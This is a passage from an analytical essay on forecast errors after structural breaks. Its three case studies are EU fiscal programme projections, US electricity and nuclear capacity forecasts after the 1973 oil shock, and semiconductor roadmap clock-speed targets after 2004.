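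These averages cover both good and bad years. The largest errors came in 2009, 2010 and 2020, when debt exceeded projections by up to almost 11 points on average. In 2009 and 2010 the main cause was debt that governments took on when they nationalised banks, which is a stock-flow adjustment. In 2020 it was large deficits and shrinking GDP. But leaving out 2020 only lowers the average three-year error from 4.13 to 3.56 points. The median error in the high-debt countries was 7.12 points, close to their mean, so a few very bad years don't explain their large errors.

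Bachleitner and Prammer conclude that most of the error in most countries came from factors outside the government's direct control. Their figures can also be read more harshly, because governments paid less interest than they had projected, which hides part of their overspending. Excluding interest, the deficit error left after the growth adjustment rises from 0.56 to 1.14 points for all countries and from 2.31 to 3.34 points for the high-debt group, or about 42% of that group's total.

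The paper also attributes every growth error to someone other than the government, because independent bodies now produce or approve the growth forecasts. That rule only began in 2011. Before then, a finance ministry could choose a high growth forecast to make its debt path look better, and the split would still count the resulting error as bad luck. Governments can also use stock-flow adjustments to keep spending out of the deficit. On the other hand, emergency spending during the pandemic counts as the government's own departure from its plan, although few people would have wanted it to keep to that plan. The split shows well how the debt arose, but it can't fully establish who was responsible.

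### The rolling target

The average debt error grew from 2.21 points at two years to 4.13 at three, so EU governments that fell behind generally did not catch up before the end of their programmes. Each government also published a new programme every year and could change its goal then.

Suppose a government has a deficit of 3% of GDP and promises a balanced budget in three years, with most of the improvement at the end. The deficit stays at 3%, and each year the government issues the same plan with later dates.

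| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made in year 0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0 | | |
| Plan made in year 1 | | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0 | |
| Plan made in year 2 | | | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Outcome | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The government's results are always within 0.2 points of its latest plan but 3 points off the plan from three years earlier. Each new programme still puts a balanced budget three years away, but none looks badly wrong when its first result comes in.

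The early programmes followed this pattern closely. The original Pact required governments to aim for a budget "close-to-balance or in surplus". In *How Credible Are Multiannual Budgetary Plans in the EU?*, Moulin and Wierts studied the programmes that 13 countries submitted between 1998 and 2005 and found that governments repeatedly postponed reaching this target. On average, governments planned to improve their budget balance by 0.8% of GDP over three years. They fell short by 0.1 points after one year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.4 after two. After three years the shortfall was 1.1 points, so the balance had got slightly worse. Countries that started with a deficit above 2% of GDP planned an improvement of 1.6 points and missed it by 1.7.

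This happened in years without a shock on the scale of 2008, and Moulin and Wierts attribute most of it to spending. Governments had planned to cut spending by about 2% of GDP over three years but achieved less than a quarter of that. Of the 1.6-point shortfall, 1.5 points came from spending more money than planned rather than from lower GDP. Real growth was 1.5 points below forecast over the three years, but inflation was higher than expected, so GDP in money terms was on target. Inflation explains at most about a third of the overspending. Revenue fell less than planned, probably because governments that hadn't cut spending also dropped some of their promised tax cuts.

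Low nominal growth accounted for about half of the spending shortfall in countries that started with large deficits, a larger share than in the other countries. Results also varied widely between countries. Portugal, Germany, Italy, Greece and France missed their plans by the most, while Spain and Denmark met theirs or did slightly better.

The 2005 reform of the Pact set a medium-term target for each country and a minimum effort for each year. In the first programmes afterwards, governments assumed slightly lower growth and planned smaller spending cuts, but still projected about the same improvement in the budget balance over three years.

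In *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* (2022), Beetsma, Busse and colleagues studied the programmes of all 27 EU members from 1998 to 2020. Their VoxEU summary, *Good intentions without commitment*, shows that Italian governments planned better budget balances the further ahead they looked, and systematically fell short. Belgium and Portugal did much the same. Across all 27 countries, however, the average error in the budget balance was close to zero, because other governments were regularly too pessimistic. The study covers projections one year ahead, the horizon at which the harm from a rolling target is least visible.

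### Elections, spending rules and crises

Well before the financial crisis, economists had noticed that the bias differed from country to country. In *Budgetary forecasts in Europe*, an ECB working paper from February 2004, Strauch, Hallerberg and von Hagen analysed the budget and growth figures in all the programmes submitted over the previous decade. They found that the bias depended mainly on the state of the business cycle and the form of fiscal governance, meaning how a government keeps its ministers to a common budget. Some coalitions agree on fiscal targets in advance, whereas other governments rely on a strong finance minister.

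Pina and Venes (2007), in *The political economy of EDP fiscal forecasts*, reached a similar result with different data, the current-year deficit forecasts that 15 countries reported to the Commission between 1994 and 2006. Governments with agreed targets or strong spending rules were more cautious, while rules on deficits and debt made no difference. Governments facing an election were more optimistic. A finance ministry should know a good deal about its own budget once the year is under way, so at least some of the optimism was probably deliberate.

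A newer study, Kara's *Why Do Medium-Term Expenditure Forecasts Fail?* (2026), finds no benefit from spending rules and a very large effect from crises. It covers spending projections two and three years ahead in 13 advanced economies from 2005 to 2024. Six are EU members (Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden), and the others include the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Actual spending exceeded the projection by an average of 5.4% at two years and 8.1% at three.

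Kara then related the errors to economic conditions, fiscal rules and indicators for the two crises, allowing for fixed differences between countries. The error is the projection minus the outcome, so a variable with a negative coefficient is associated with more overspending. Kara rescaled the errors and the economic variables to run from 0 to 1. This makes the coefficients comparable but hard to read as percentages.

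| Variable | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.078* | 0.128* |
| GDP growth | −0.101 | −0.229* |
| Change in inflation | 0.086 | 0.217* |
| Spending rule in force | −0.008 | −0.001 |
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | −0.068* | −0.082* |
| Pandemic, 2020–22 | −0.155* | −0.195* |

\* Significant at the 5% level or better.

Kara reports the spread of the errors before and after rescaling, so the effects can be roughly converted into shares of projected spending. For projections three years ahead, the pandemic years added overspending of about 17% of projected spending, and the financial crisis about 7%. The model explains around 6% of the variation in errors at either horizon without the two crisis indicators, and about 25% with them. Crises are therefore by far the most important factor in the study, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and the crisis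 indicators can only be assigned in hindsight.

Kara calls unemployment the most consistent economic influence. Higher unemployment goes with less overspending, which is surprising because it should push benefit spending above plan. Kara suggests that forecasters become more cautious when the labour market is weak. The coefficients for unemployment, growth and inflation all lose significance once the model accounts for everything that affected all countries in a given year, so these results are much weaker than the one for crises.

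The lack of any effect from spending rules doesn't necessarily contradict Pina and Venes. They looked at how strong the rules were, while Kara recorded only whether a country had a rule, and a government can easily adopt a rule that does not bind it.

### Independent forecasts as a remedy

In the mid-2000s, Jonung and Larch linked budget overruns to optimistic growth forecasts and proposed that someone other than finance ministries produce the forecasts. Since 2011, EU rules have required an independent institution to produce or endorse the growth forecast behind each national budget.

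The best argument for the rule is the effect of growth errors, which Beetsma and colleagues found to be the most important explanation for errors in the budget balance. Each point by which growth fell short of the projection worsened the balance by about a quarter of a point. They also found signs that budget projections were more accurate where the independent institution appeared often in the media. Publicity may make it harder for a government to ignore the institution, though countries whose newspapers report on fiscal councils may be more careful with their budgets anyway.

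Most countries chose the weaker option of having an institution endorse the budget forecast rather than write it. Refusing to endorse a forecast can throw the budget process into crisis, so the institution will tolerate a fair amount of optimism before it refuses. VoxEU reports that Beetsma and colleagues would prefer the institutions to write the forecasts.

The European Commission's record suggests that even independent forecasts would have limits. The Commission is independent of national governments and makes its own debt forecasts, but only for the current and following year. Bachleitner and Prammer found that its one-year-ahead forecasts were about as inaccurate as the governments' and also too optimistic on average. Its largest errors were also in 2009 and 2020. It did somewhat better on the high-debt countries, where it expected debt to rise over the following year while the governments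 expected it to hold steady. But it forecast an increase of about 0.6 points for those countries, and the actual increase was 3.6.

It is also hard to see an improvement after 2011. Governments overestimated their debt between 2005 and 2007, before the rule existed, and again between 2017 and 2019. Growth was strong in both periods, so the later overestimates are not clear evidence that the rule made governments more cautious.

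The split of the debt error suggests that perfect growth forecasts would have removed about 1.7 points of the average 4.1-point error at three years, and 3.9 of the 8 points in the high-debt countries. No real institution would get near that, since much of the growth error came from recessions that nobody predicted. Independent forecasters also have no control over bank rescues or over ministers who spend more than they planned. Moulin and Wierts found that this overspending was the main problem in the calmer years, and therefore recommended stronger controls on spending.

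## American electricity demand and nuclear construction after 1973

A large power station could take a decade from order to completion, so in the early 1970s American utilities ordered plants for the demand they expected ten years later. Electricity use had grown about 7% a year for decades, doubling roughly every ten years, and most utilities planned on that growth continuing.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected reactors to supply much of that growth. According to Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, the AEC designed a 1962 forecast to make the case for nuclear plants, combining past growth in electricity use with optimistic estimates of nuclear costs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later reported that the lowest figures in the AEC's *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974) were 230 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear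 capacity by 1985 and 850 GW by 2000. A large reactor supplies about 1 GW. Actual capacity was about 79 GW in 1985 and 98 GW in 2000, according to federal statistics.

The AEC published these figures in February 1974, four months after Arab oil producers began their embargo, so it had already made some allowance for the shock. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, adopted one of the AEC's four cases for its *Nuclear Energy Center Site Survey* of 1975. That case assumed higher energy prices, slower economic growth and the greatest possible effort to save energy. Even so, projected electricity demand reached about 7 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2000, which implies growth of about 5% a year. Actual generation that year was 3.8 trillion.

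In 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the AEC's research, cut the lowest projections of nuclear capacity to 160 GW by 1985 and 625 GW by 2000. In its highest case, reactors would produce about twice as much energy in 2000 as in its lowest, which would require roughly 1,300 GW if the plants ran at the same capacity factor.

### From expensive oil to cancelled reactors

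The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within a few months, and electricity bills rose most where utilities burned oil. By March 1975, the NRC reported, 500 kWh cost a household $37 in the New York area and $7 in Seattle, which had cheap hydroelectric power. National electricity use hardly grew in 1974, but many planners thought expensive oil would help the nuclear industry. They expected customers to save some electricity because of its price, but also to switch to it as oil and gas became scarce. The NRC thought the switching might be the larger effect in some regions.

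Slower sales hurt utilities because they needed about $3.50 of assets for every dollar of yearly revenue. Outside money also covered a growing share of their funding, rising from 44% in 1965 to 67% in 1973. Interest rates rose during the 1970s while plants were taking longer to build. AEC cost studies put total project time at five years for plants started in 1967 and nine years for those started in mid-1974.

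High interest rates add more to the cost of a plant that takes longer to build. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on labour and materials, evenly over five years, and borrows all of it at 6%. Interest adds about $160 million before the plant opens. Over nine years at 12%, interest adds about $740 million, and the plant earns no revenue in the meantime.

Planners had also underestimated costs from the start. In 1979 dollars, the predicted cost of a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose from about $290 in the mid-1960s to $680 in 1973–74, and the actual cost by the 1980s was about $2,200.

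Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they placed their last order of the century in 1978. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a study whose cost data end in 1976, called the industry's history a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story". So the slump was well under way by March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and required changes to other plants, which delayed the unfinished ones and raised their costs.

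The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared widely differing paths for nuclear growth that year. GAO's *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power* noted that reactors made up 9% of the country's generating capacity but had supplied more than half of the growth in electricity output since 1972. Utilities had ordered those reactors before the oil shock.

In all, utilities cancelled about 120 of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered after 1973.

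### Ten years and twenty-five years of slower growth

The table extends the old 7% trend from 1973, when the country generated 1.86 trillion kWh, and compares it with actual generation.

| | 1983 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% trend (trillion kWh) | 3.66 | 10.10 |
| Actual generation (trillion kWh) | 2.31 | 3.62 |
| Actual growth per year since 1973 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Shortfall from trend | 37% | 64% |
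| Years behind trend | 7 | 15 |

Demand's lag behind the projection, measured in years, doubled after 1983 because growth, though slightly faster than before, was still far below 7%. A delay alone would have left the lag constant. The slope of the trend had changed, and after 25 years demand was almost two-thirds below the projected total.

Slower demand cannot explain the whole nuclear shortfall, however. In early 1976 J. A. Lane of Oak Ridge used the published studies to draw up a forecast for 2000. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) projected a total of 6.2 trillion kWh, with 4.16 trillion from reactors and 1.37 trillion from coal. Reactors actually produced about 0.75 trillion, and coal plants about 1.97 trillion. Coal plants generated over 40% more than forecast, even though the market was much smaller than Lane expected.

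Lane forecast that reactors would supply 67% of all electricity, but they supplied 20%. Even if he had forecast total demand correctly, a 67% share would have made his nuclear figure 3.4 times the actual one. On a logarithmic scale, the error in total demand accounts for about 30% of the error in his nuclear forecast, and the error in the nuclear share accounts for about 70%.

That split probably gives slower demand too little weight. Existing coal plants kept running, so weak demand mostly reduced the need for new plants. Lane had expected reactors to supply more than 90% of the growth after 1975. Based on growth since 1975 instead of totals, slower demand accounts for a little over 40%. The rest is mainly due to the high cost and slow construction of reactors, which made coal the easier choice.

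### Five reactors in Washington State

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency that built power stations for local utilities, had three reactors planned or under construction by the mid-1970s. In June 1976 the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold the region's federal hydroelectric power, warned utilities that it could not promise to meet the growth in their needs after mid-1983. The following month 88 utilities agreed to pay for shares in two more reactors, even if the plants never produced electricity.

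The estimated cost of all five reactors rose from about $4 billion in an early estimate to about $24 billion by 1981, when interest rates were very high and demand was well below forecast. The agency stopped work on the two newest reactors that year and cancelled them in January 1982. In 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts, and the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in American history at the time. Only one of the five reactors was finished, and it opened in 1984.

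The utilities signed for the last two reactors almost three years after the oil shock. They had time to see that demand growth had slowed, but they assumed it would recover.

### Plants that arrive after the shock

Orders placed before a shock keep adding capacity long after it. Nuclear capacity more than tripled between the end of 1974 and 1990, from about 30 GW to about 100 GW, although no reactor ordered between 1974 and 1990 was completed. Anyone tracking only capacity would have seen strong growth for more than a decade after new orders collapsed. Data centres take less time to build, but those opening in 2026 also reflect earlier decisions.

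Surplus generating capacity appeared quickly. Between the summers of 1973 and 1974, peak demand rose by 0.6% while capacity rose by 6.2%, according to the NRC's figures. Spare capacity grew from 28% of peak demand to 35%, well above the 20% that many utilities aimed for. A utility that started with 20% spare capacity would have almost 50% after five years if capacity grew 7% a year and demand grew 2.5%. Customers of a regulated utility normally pay for idle plants through higher prices, which can reduce demand further.

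Utilities could still cancel plants that they had barely started. In April 1975 they planned to add 145 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 1984, but they added about 39 GW, or 27% of the plan. The surplus would have been much larger if they had kept to the plan. Long construction times therefore make a committed-path projection fairly reliable for the next few years, but they also give planners more time to abandon projects due later.

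Even near-term projections could be off by years. At the end of 1974, utilities expected to have about 56 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 1977, mostly from plants already far along. They did not reach that level until around 1981.

Forecasts of capacity in 1980, collected by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, had begun to fall before the embargo.

| Forecast made in | US nuclear capacity in 1980 (GW) |
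|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
| 1971 | 151 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |
| Actual | about 52 |

Forecasters cut their projection of 1980 nuclear capacity between 1971 and 1972, before the oil shock of 1973, so the shock can't have caused that cut. The 1974 forecast, made only six years ahead, was still almost twice the actual capacity, while the 1962 forecast was the closest. The surge in reactor orders in the late 1960s had made later forecasters more confident and less accurate.

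### Cutting the growth rate a little each year

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, collects utilities' ten-year projections of electricity demand. Plotted together, the projections from the 1970s and early 1980s look like a fan, because each year's line starts near the latest demand figure and rises a little less steeply than the one before. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989), a follow-up to a 1985 paper by Nelson and Peck, examined whether forecasters should have done better. All the projections published since 1974 had proved too high.

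The second column of the next table gives the projected rates from a chart by NREL, the government's renewable energy laboratory. The third gives the rates a forecaster would have projected by simply averaging growth over the previous ten years, if growth had fallen from 7% to 2.5% at the end of 1973 and stayed there.

| Projection made in | NERC's ten-year growth rate | Average of previous ten years |
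|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The two columns never differ by more than half a point, so utilities adjusted about as slowly as if they had given a boom year in the late 1960s the same weight as the latest year. This doesn't prove that they used such a rule, since NERC combined the projections of many companies with different methods. The 1977 projection implied 74% more demand after ten years, but generation rose by about 21%.

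Forecasters had some reason to think that growth was only delayed. Generation rose by just 0.3% in 1974 and 2.7% in 1975, but those were recession years, and in 1976 it rose by 6.3%. An advisory committee to the Federal Power Commission had described this path in December 1974 in its "historic growth" case, a brief slowdown followed by a return to past trends. The committee also published lower cases, including one with almost no growth, which it did not consider among the most likely.

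Prices made the change harder to recognise. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, which covers projections from 1974 to 1983, attributes the forecast errors to an unexpected slowdown in economic growth and to forecasters either expecting high electricity prices to fall back or underestimating how strongly customers would respond. Customers also took time to respond, because households usually wait until a refrigerator breaks before buying a more efficient one. A single price rise can therefore hold demand growth down for years, and a forecaster who expects the whole effect at once will keep predicting a recovery too early.

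Utilities also had an incentive to plan for high demand. The NRC noted that they, and generally their regulators, considered a shortage worse than idle plants. That can justify building some spare capacity, but not raising the demand forecast itself, because a planner who does both allows for the same risk twice.

By the early 1990s utilities were underestimating growth in demand instead of overestimating it, and NREL reported that they had raised their projections slightly in response. In 2004 an article in a trade magazine claimed that NERC now consistently underestimated growth. A reader replied in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* that the article's comparison was invalid, partly because it ignored the weather, so it is unclear how far the forecasters had overcorrected.

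### Whether the miss was typical

Craig and his co-authors reviewed forecasts of total American energy use in 2000, most of them made two or more decades ahead. The last official forecast before the embargo projected that energy use would grow 3.6% a year to 201 exajoules (EJ). Actual use was 103 EJ. In 1975 the government cut its forecast to 172 EJ, which was still more than 65% too high. Almost all of the dozens of forecasts in a 1979 Department of Energy review were also too high. The AEC case that the NRC used for electricity demand was about 84% too high, an ordinary error for the time. The AEC's lowest nuclear projection was unusually far off, at almost nine times the outcome.

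Agreement between forecasters was poor evidence that they were right. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, observed that most methods extrapolated past trends, and that when forecasters relied on a panel of experts, the experts had presumably extrapolated too. Forecasters disagreed far more about nuclear power. Lane found forecasts of nuclear energy use in 2000 ranging from 3 to 94 quads (a quad is about 1.06 EJ). He considered the range too wide for a consensus and chose a figure near ERDA's lower cases, about 44 quads. Actual use was about 8 quads.

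Higher prices alone do not explain why forecasts of total energy use were too high. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed roughly the right oil and electricity prices for 2000, but their forecast of energy use was more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this kind produce the correct total only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models took their coefficients from earlier decades and could not represent new, more efficient technology well. In the terms used for IMF programmes, much of the error was in the model, and it remained after forecasters knew about the shock.

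Forecasters had sometimes underestimated growth. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future predicted energy use in 1980 almost exactly, but only because growth was faster than projected in the 1960s and slower than projected after the embargo. Its middle projection for 2000 was 37% too high. Correcting the 1972 forecasts for the errors of the 1960s would have raised them and made them less accurate.

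In a study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, Huss found that econometric models did no better than extrapolation and judgement. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission instead looked at what people used electricity for. By the end of the decade, almost every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so that source of growth was nearly exhausted. The commission correctly concluded that the state's electricity demand would grow more slowly.

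## Processor clock speeds and the semiconductor roadmap after 2004

Chipmakers planned together, unlike American utilities, which planned their own power stations. In 1992 the American chip industry began publishing joint technical targets covering the next fifteen years. Firms from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the targets became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with a new edition every second year. The 2001 edition had 839 volunteer experts, just over half of them from chipmakers and most of the others from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes (ITRS, 2001).

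A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, masks, materials and measuring instruments at about the same time, mostly from different companies. A supplier that finishes three years early has no customers, and a late one delays the others. The roadmap gave them common dates. It started from Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years, and set out what the industry had to develop to maintain that pace. The targets were therefore commitments, and partly self-fulfilling. *The ITRS and MOORE's Law*, a dissertation chapter, credits Moore's outlook with forcing research centres to make it come true.

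One row of the tables listed the clock speed of the fastest processors. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and at one gigahertz (GHz) the clock ticks a billion times a second. In the 1990s clock speeds doubled about every two years.

### Dennard scaling and leakage

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could also be faster without overheating. A transistor is a switch, and each time it switches it has to charge a small capacitance C to the supply voltage V. If it does this f times a second, it uses power of roughly

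P = CV²f

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor, the capacitance and voltage each fall to about 0.7 of their old values. The transistor switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock speed can rise by the same factor. Each transistor then uses half the power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4), and twice as many fit into the same area, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off the same heat as before.

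The table shows what one such shrink does to the heat if the voltage stops falling.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

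The supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but a little current flows even below it. This leakage grows tenfold each time engineers lower the threshold by a fixed amount, at least 60 millivolts at room temperature and more in a hot chip. The amount depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, so it doesn't shrink with the transistor. A transistor switches slowly unless the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so engineers couldn't keep lowering the supply voltage and leave the threshold alone.

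According to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), the roadmap's device specialists planned to lower the threshold voltage for high-speed chips from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007. They expected leakage to rise a hundredfold over that period and to reach a thousand times the 2001 level by 2016. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate, which was by then less than 2 nanometres thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through.

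Leakage had been negligible when transistors were large. By the mid-2000s it made up a substantial part of the power a processor used, and further cuts in voltage would have increased leakage power by more than they reduced switching power. Manufacturers therefore held voltages close to one volt, and each new generation moved towards the right-hand columns of the table.

### Intel's cancellations and the missed targets

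Intel ran into the problem of rising power use in February 2004, when it released a new version of its Pentium 4 built from smaller transistors. At 3.4 GHz its rated power was 103 watts, compared with 89 for the older version, partly because it had more than twice as many transistors. In May Intel cancelled the Pentium 4's planned successor, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk, and turned to chips with two cores, each a complete processor. In October it also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4, and the fastest Pentium 4 it ever sold ran at 3.8 GHz.

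The next table compares these speeds with the targets in the 2001 roadmap and in ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) and *Executive Summary* (2007). The last two columns give the highest speed that Intel had offered in a desktop processor by that year, and the highest from any maker, according to company specifications. Both columns include the short bursts of extra speed that newer chips allow.

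| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2003 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) | Intel desktop record (GHz) | Record for any maker (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.1 | 3.0 | | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

The records from 2007 onwards belong to IBM's servers and mainframes, whose buyers pay for elaborate cooling. The 2003 edition's target for 2010 was almost three times the speed of even those machines, and nearly four times that of Intel's desktop chips. Its target for 2016 was nine times the speed of Intel's desktop chips. Intel did not pass the target for 2004, 4.2 GHz, until 2014.

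The 2003 starting figures were within about 7% of the outcome, but the projected growth rate was wrong. The 2003 edition projected that clock speeds would rise by a third each year until 2007, but they hardly rose after 2004. In 2007 the roadmap's design group cut the projected growth to about 8% a year, and the 2011 edition cut it to about 4%. Both records in the table grew by less than 2% a year between 2007 and 2016, so even the corrected projection was twice Intel's clock speed by 2016.

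Forecasters also grew more optimistic just before the break, as they had about nuclear power in the late 1960s. The roadmap's 1999 edition projected 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to the trade site Design & Reuse, and the 2001 edition raised that to 5.2 GHz. The target for 2007 rose from 6.7 GHz in the 2001 edition to 9.3 GHz in the 2003 edition. The oldest of the three projections for 2005 was again the closest.

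### Transistor counts and many cores

Intel's new Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors. Its six-core desktop processor of 2010 had 1.17 billion, more than three doublings in six years, while the record clock speed had risen by 0.1 GHz. The newer chip was about twice as large, so transistors per square millimetre rose only about fourfold, close to the doubling every three years that the 2003 ITRS assumed for a chip of constant size. The two chips differ in design, so the match is rough, but it suggests that the industry carried out its plan to shrink transistors. The mistake, in the terms used earlier for IMF programmes, was in the model that predicted faster clocks from smaller transistors.

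Designers used the extra transistors for more cores because two slow cores can do more work than a fast one for the same power. Near a chip's normal operating point, the clock speed it can sustain rises roughly in line with the voltage. Raising the clock speed therefore increases power use both directly and through the higher voltage, whose effect Naffziger (2006), a processor designer, lists as a "quadratic power impact". If a designer cuts voltage and clock speed by 20%, a core uses about half the power (0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as the original one but can do 1.6 times the work.

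Making a single core more complex increased its area proportionally more than its performance. Kahng cites Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a new processor design takes two to three times the area of its predecessor but performs only about 50% better.

Two cores only help if the software can divide its work between them. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

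1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 90% parallel runs 4.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one, and never more than ten times as fast however many cores it has. Hennessy (2020), a computer architect, blames this limit for ending what he calls the "easy" multicore era.

Progress slowed sharply for programs that had to run on one core. The US National Research Council's report *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that exponential growth in single-processor performance had ended and that parallel computing would have to take its place. According to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, *Computer Architecture*, single-processor performance grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 but only 23% a year from 2003 to 2011. By 2011 it was therefore less than a fifth of what the old trend would have given. Growth then fell to about 12% a year, and to 3.5% after 2015.

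Performance could still rise by 23% a year with an almost constant clock speed because it also depends on how much work a processor does per clock cycle. Designers increased that amount with larger on-chip memories and better ways of working on several instructions at once.

The trend held up much better for parallel work. The top speed on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test, rose about 420-fold in the nine years before November 2004 and about 480-fold in the nine years after. The leading machine of 2004, IBM's BlueGene/L, used more than 30,000 processors running at only 0.7 GHz. These figures overstate the improvement in the chips, because supercomputers also became larger and used more electricity.

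Graphics processors took the same approach further. They have thousands of simple arithmetic units because they were designed to calculate the colours of millions of pixels at once. From about 2007, programmers could easily use them for other calculations. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and ran at about 1.5 GHz, less than half the speed of the last Pentium 4s. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* describes how the roadmap's planners followed the market by adding graphics cores to their model processors for the 2013 edition.

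Transistor counts eventually fell behind too. Hennessy shows that Intel's processors came to have about a tenth as many transistors as Moore's law projected, and that the cost per transistor improved even more slowly because factories had become so expensive.

### Early warnings

One can object that this case is weak evidence about shocks, because nothing sudden hit the chip industry from outside in 2004 and engineers had foreseen the physical limit it reached. Dennard and his colleagues noted in their 1974 paper that leakage below the threshold voltage would not scale with the rest of the transistor. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior vice-president at Intel, told a conference that processors would run at 10 to 30 GHz within ten years. But he added, in a passage that Kapoor (2011) quotes, that if nothing changed they would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor.

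The roadmap's contributors also wrote in 2001 that traditional scaling was beginning to reach the limits of its materials. Kahng, who led the design group for that edition, told a summer school in June 2002 that clock speeds could no longer double with each generation. Half of the past gains had come from smaller transistors and half from dividing each instruction into shorter steps, a method designers had almost exhausted. He also said that the "power knob" was running out, since engineers were now lowering voltage by only 15% per generation instead of 30%. By the formula above, that raises heat per unit of area by about 45% each generation.

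In 2001, his group slowed the projected growth to a doubling about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. The 2003 edition, published a year after his talk, raised most of the targets again.

Part of the reason is that the figures were requirements as well as predictions. The 2001 ITRS said that its headline tables gave a "top-down business incentive" to offset the specialist groups' tendency to be conservative. Lower targets would have let suppliers relax. The tables marked in red any target that no known manufacturing method could meet, and the roadmap called it "a serious mistake" to treat every number as sure to be achieved.

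Readers have mistaken the semiconductor roadmap's targets for measurements. In Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the source note for the chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* lists targets from the 2002 roadmap as "data" for 2001 to 2016. A chart that joins past measurements to an industry's targets will show an unbroken trend whatever happens later.

The structure of the tables also delayed the correction. Many rows depended on a few leading ones, so changing a leading row changed the others by default. In the 2005 edition, clock speed still rose at the same rate as the speed of a single transistor, about 17% a year until 2022, which would be right if heat were no constraint. The design group did not add a limit on total power to its clock-speed model until 2007, when it set the limit at around 120 watts per chip. The 2001 edition had assumed that the allowable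 power of a high-performance chip would rise from 130 watts to 288 watts by 2016.

Past success made the warnings easier to discount. The 1999 edition of the roadmap had warned that unsolved problems could stop further shrinking by 2005, but the industry then shrank transistors faster than planned. Engineers who expected another solution were extrapolating from a good record. In 2000 the planners had also published a cautious "without innovation" scenario, in which clock speeds would double every four years until 2005 and every six years afterwards. It implied about 1.7 GHz in 2005, less than half the speed Intel reached, and about 3.4 GHz in 2011, a little below the actual figure.

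The stall in clock speeds was a structural break, so the objection that it was not an outside shock is correct. Experts had described its cause decades earlier but could not say when it would take effect. Intel's engineers knew more about leakage than any outside forecaster, yet the company was still developing faster chips until months before it abandoned them. Despite the published warnings, the effect on anyone using the 2003 projections was much the same as that of an unforeseen event.

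### The goal and the means

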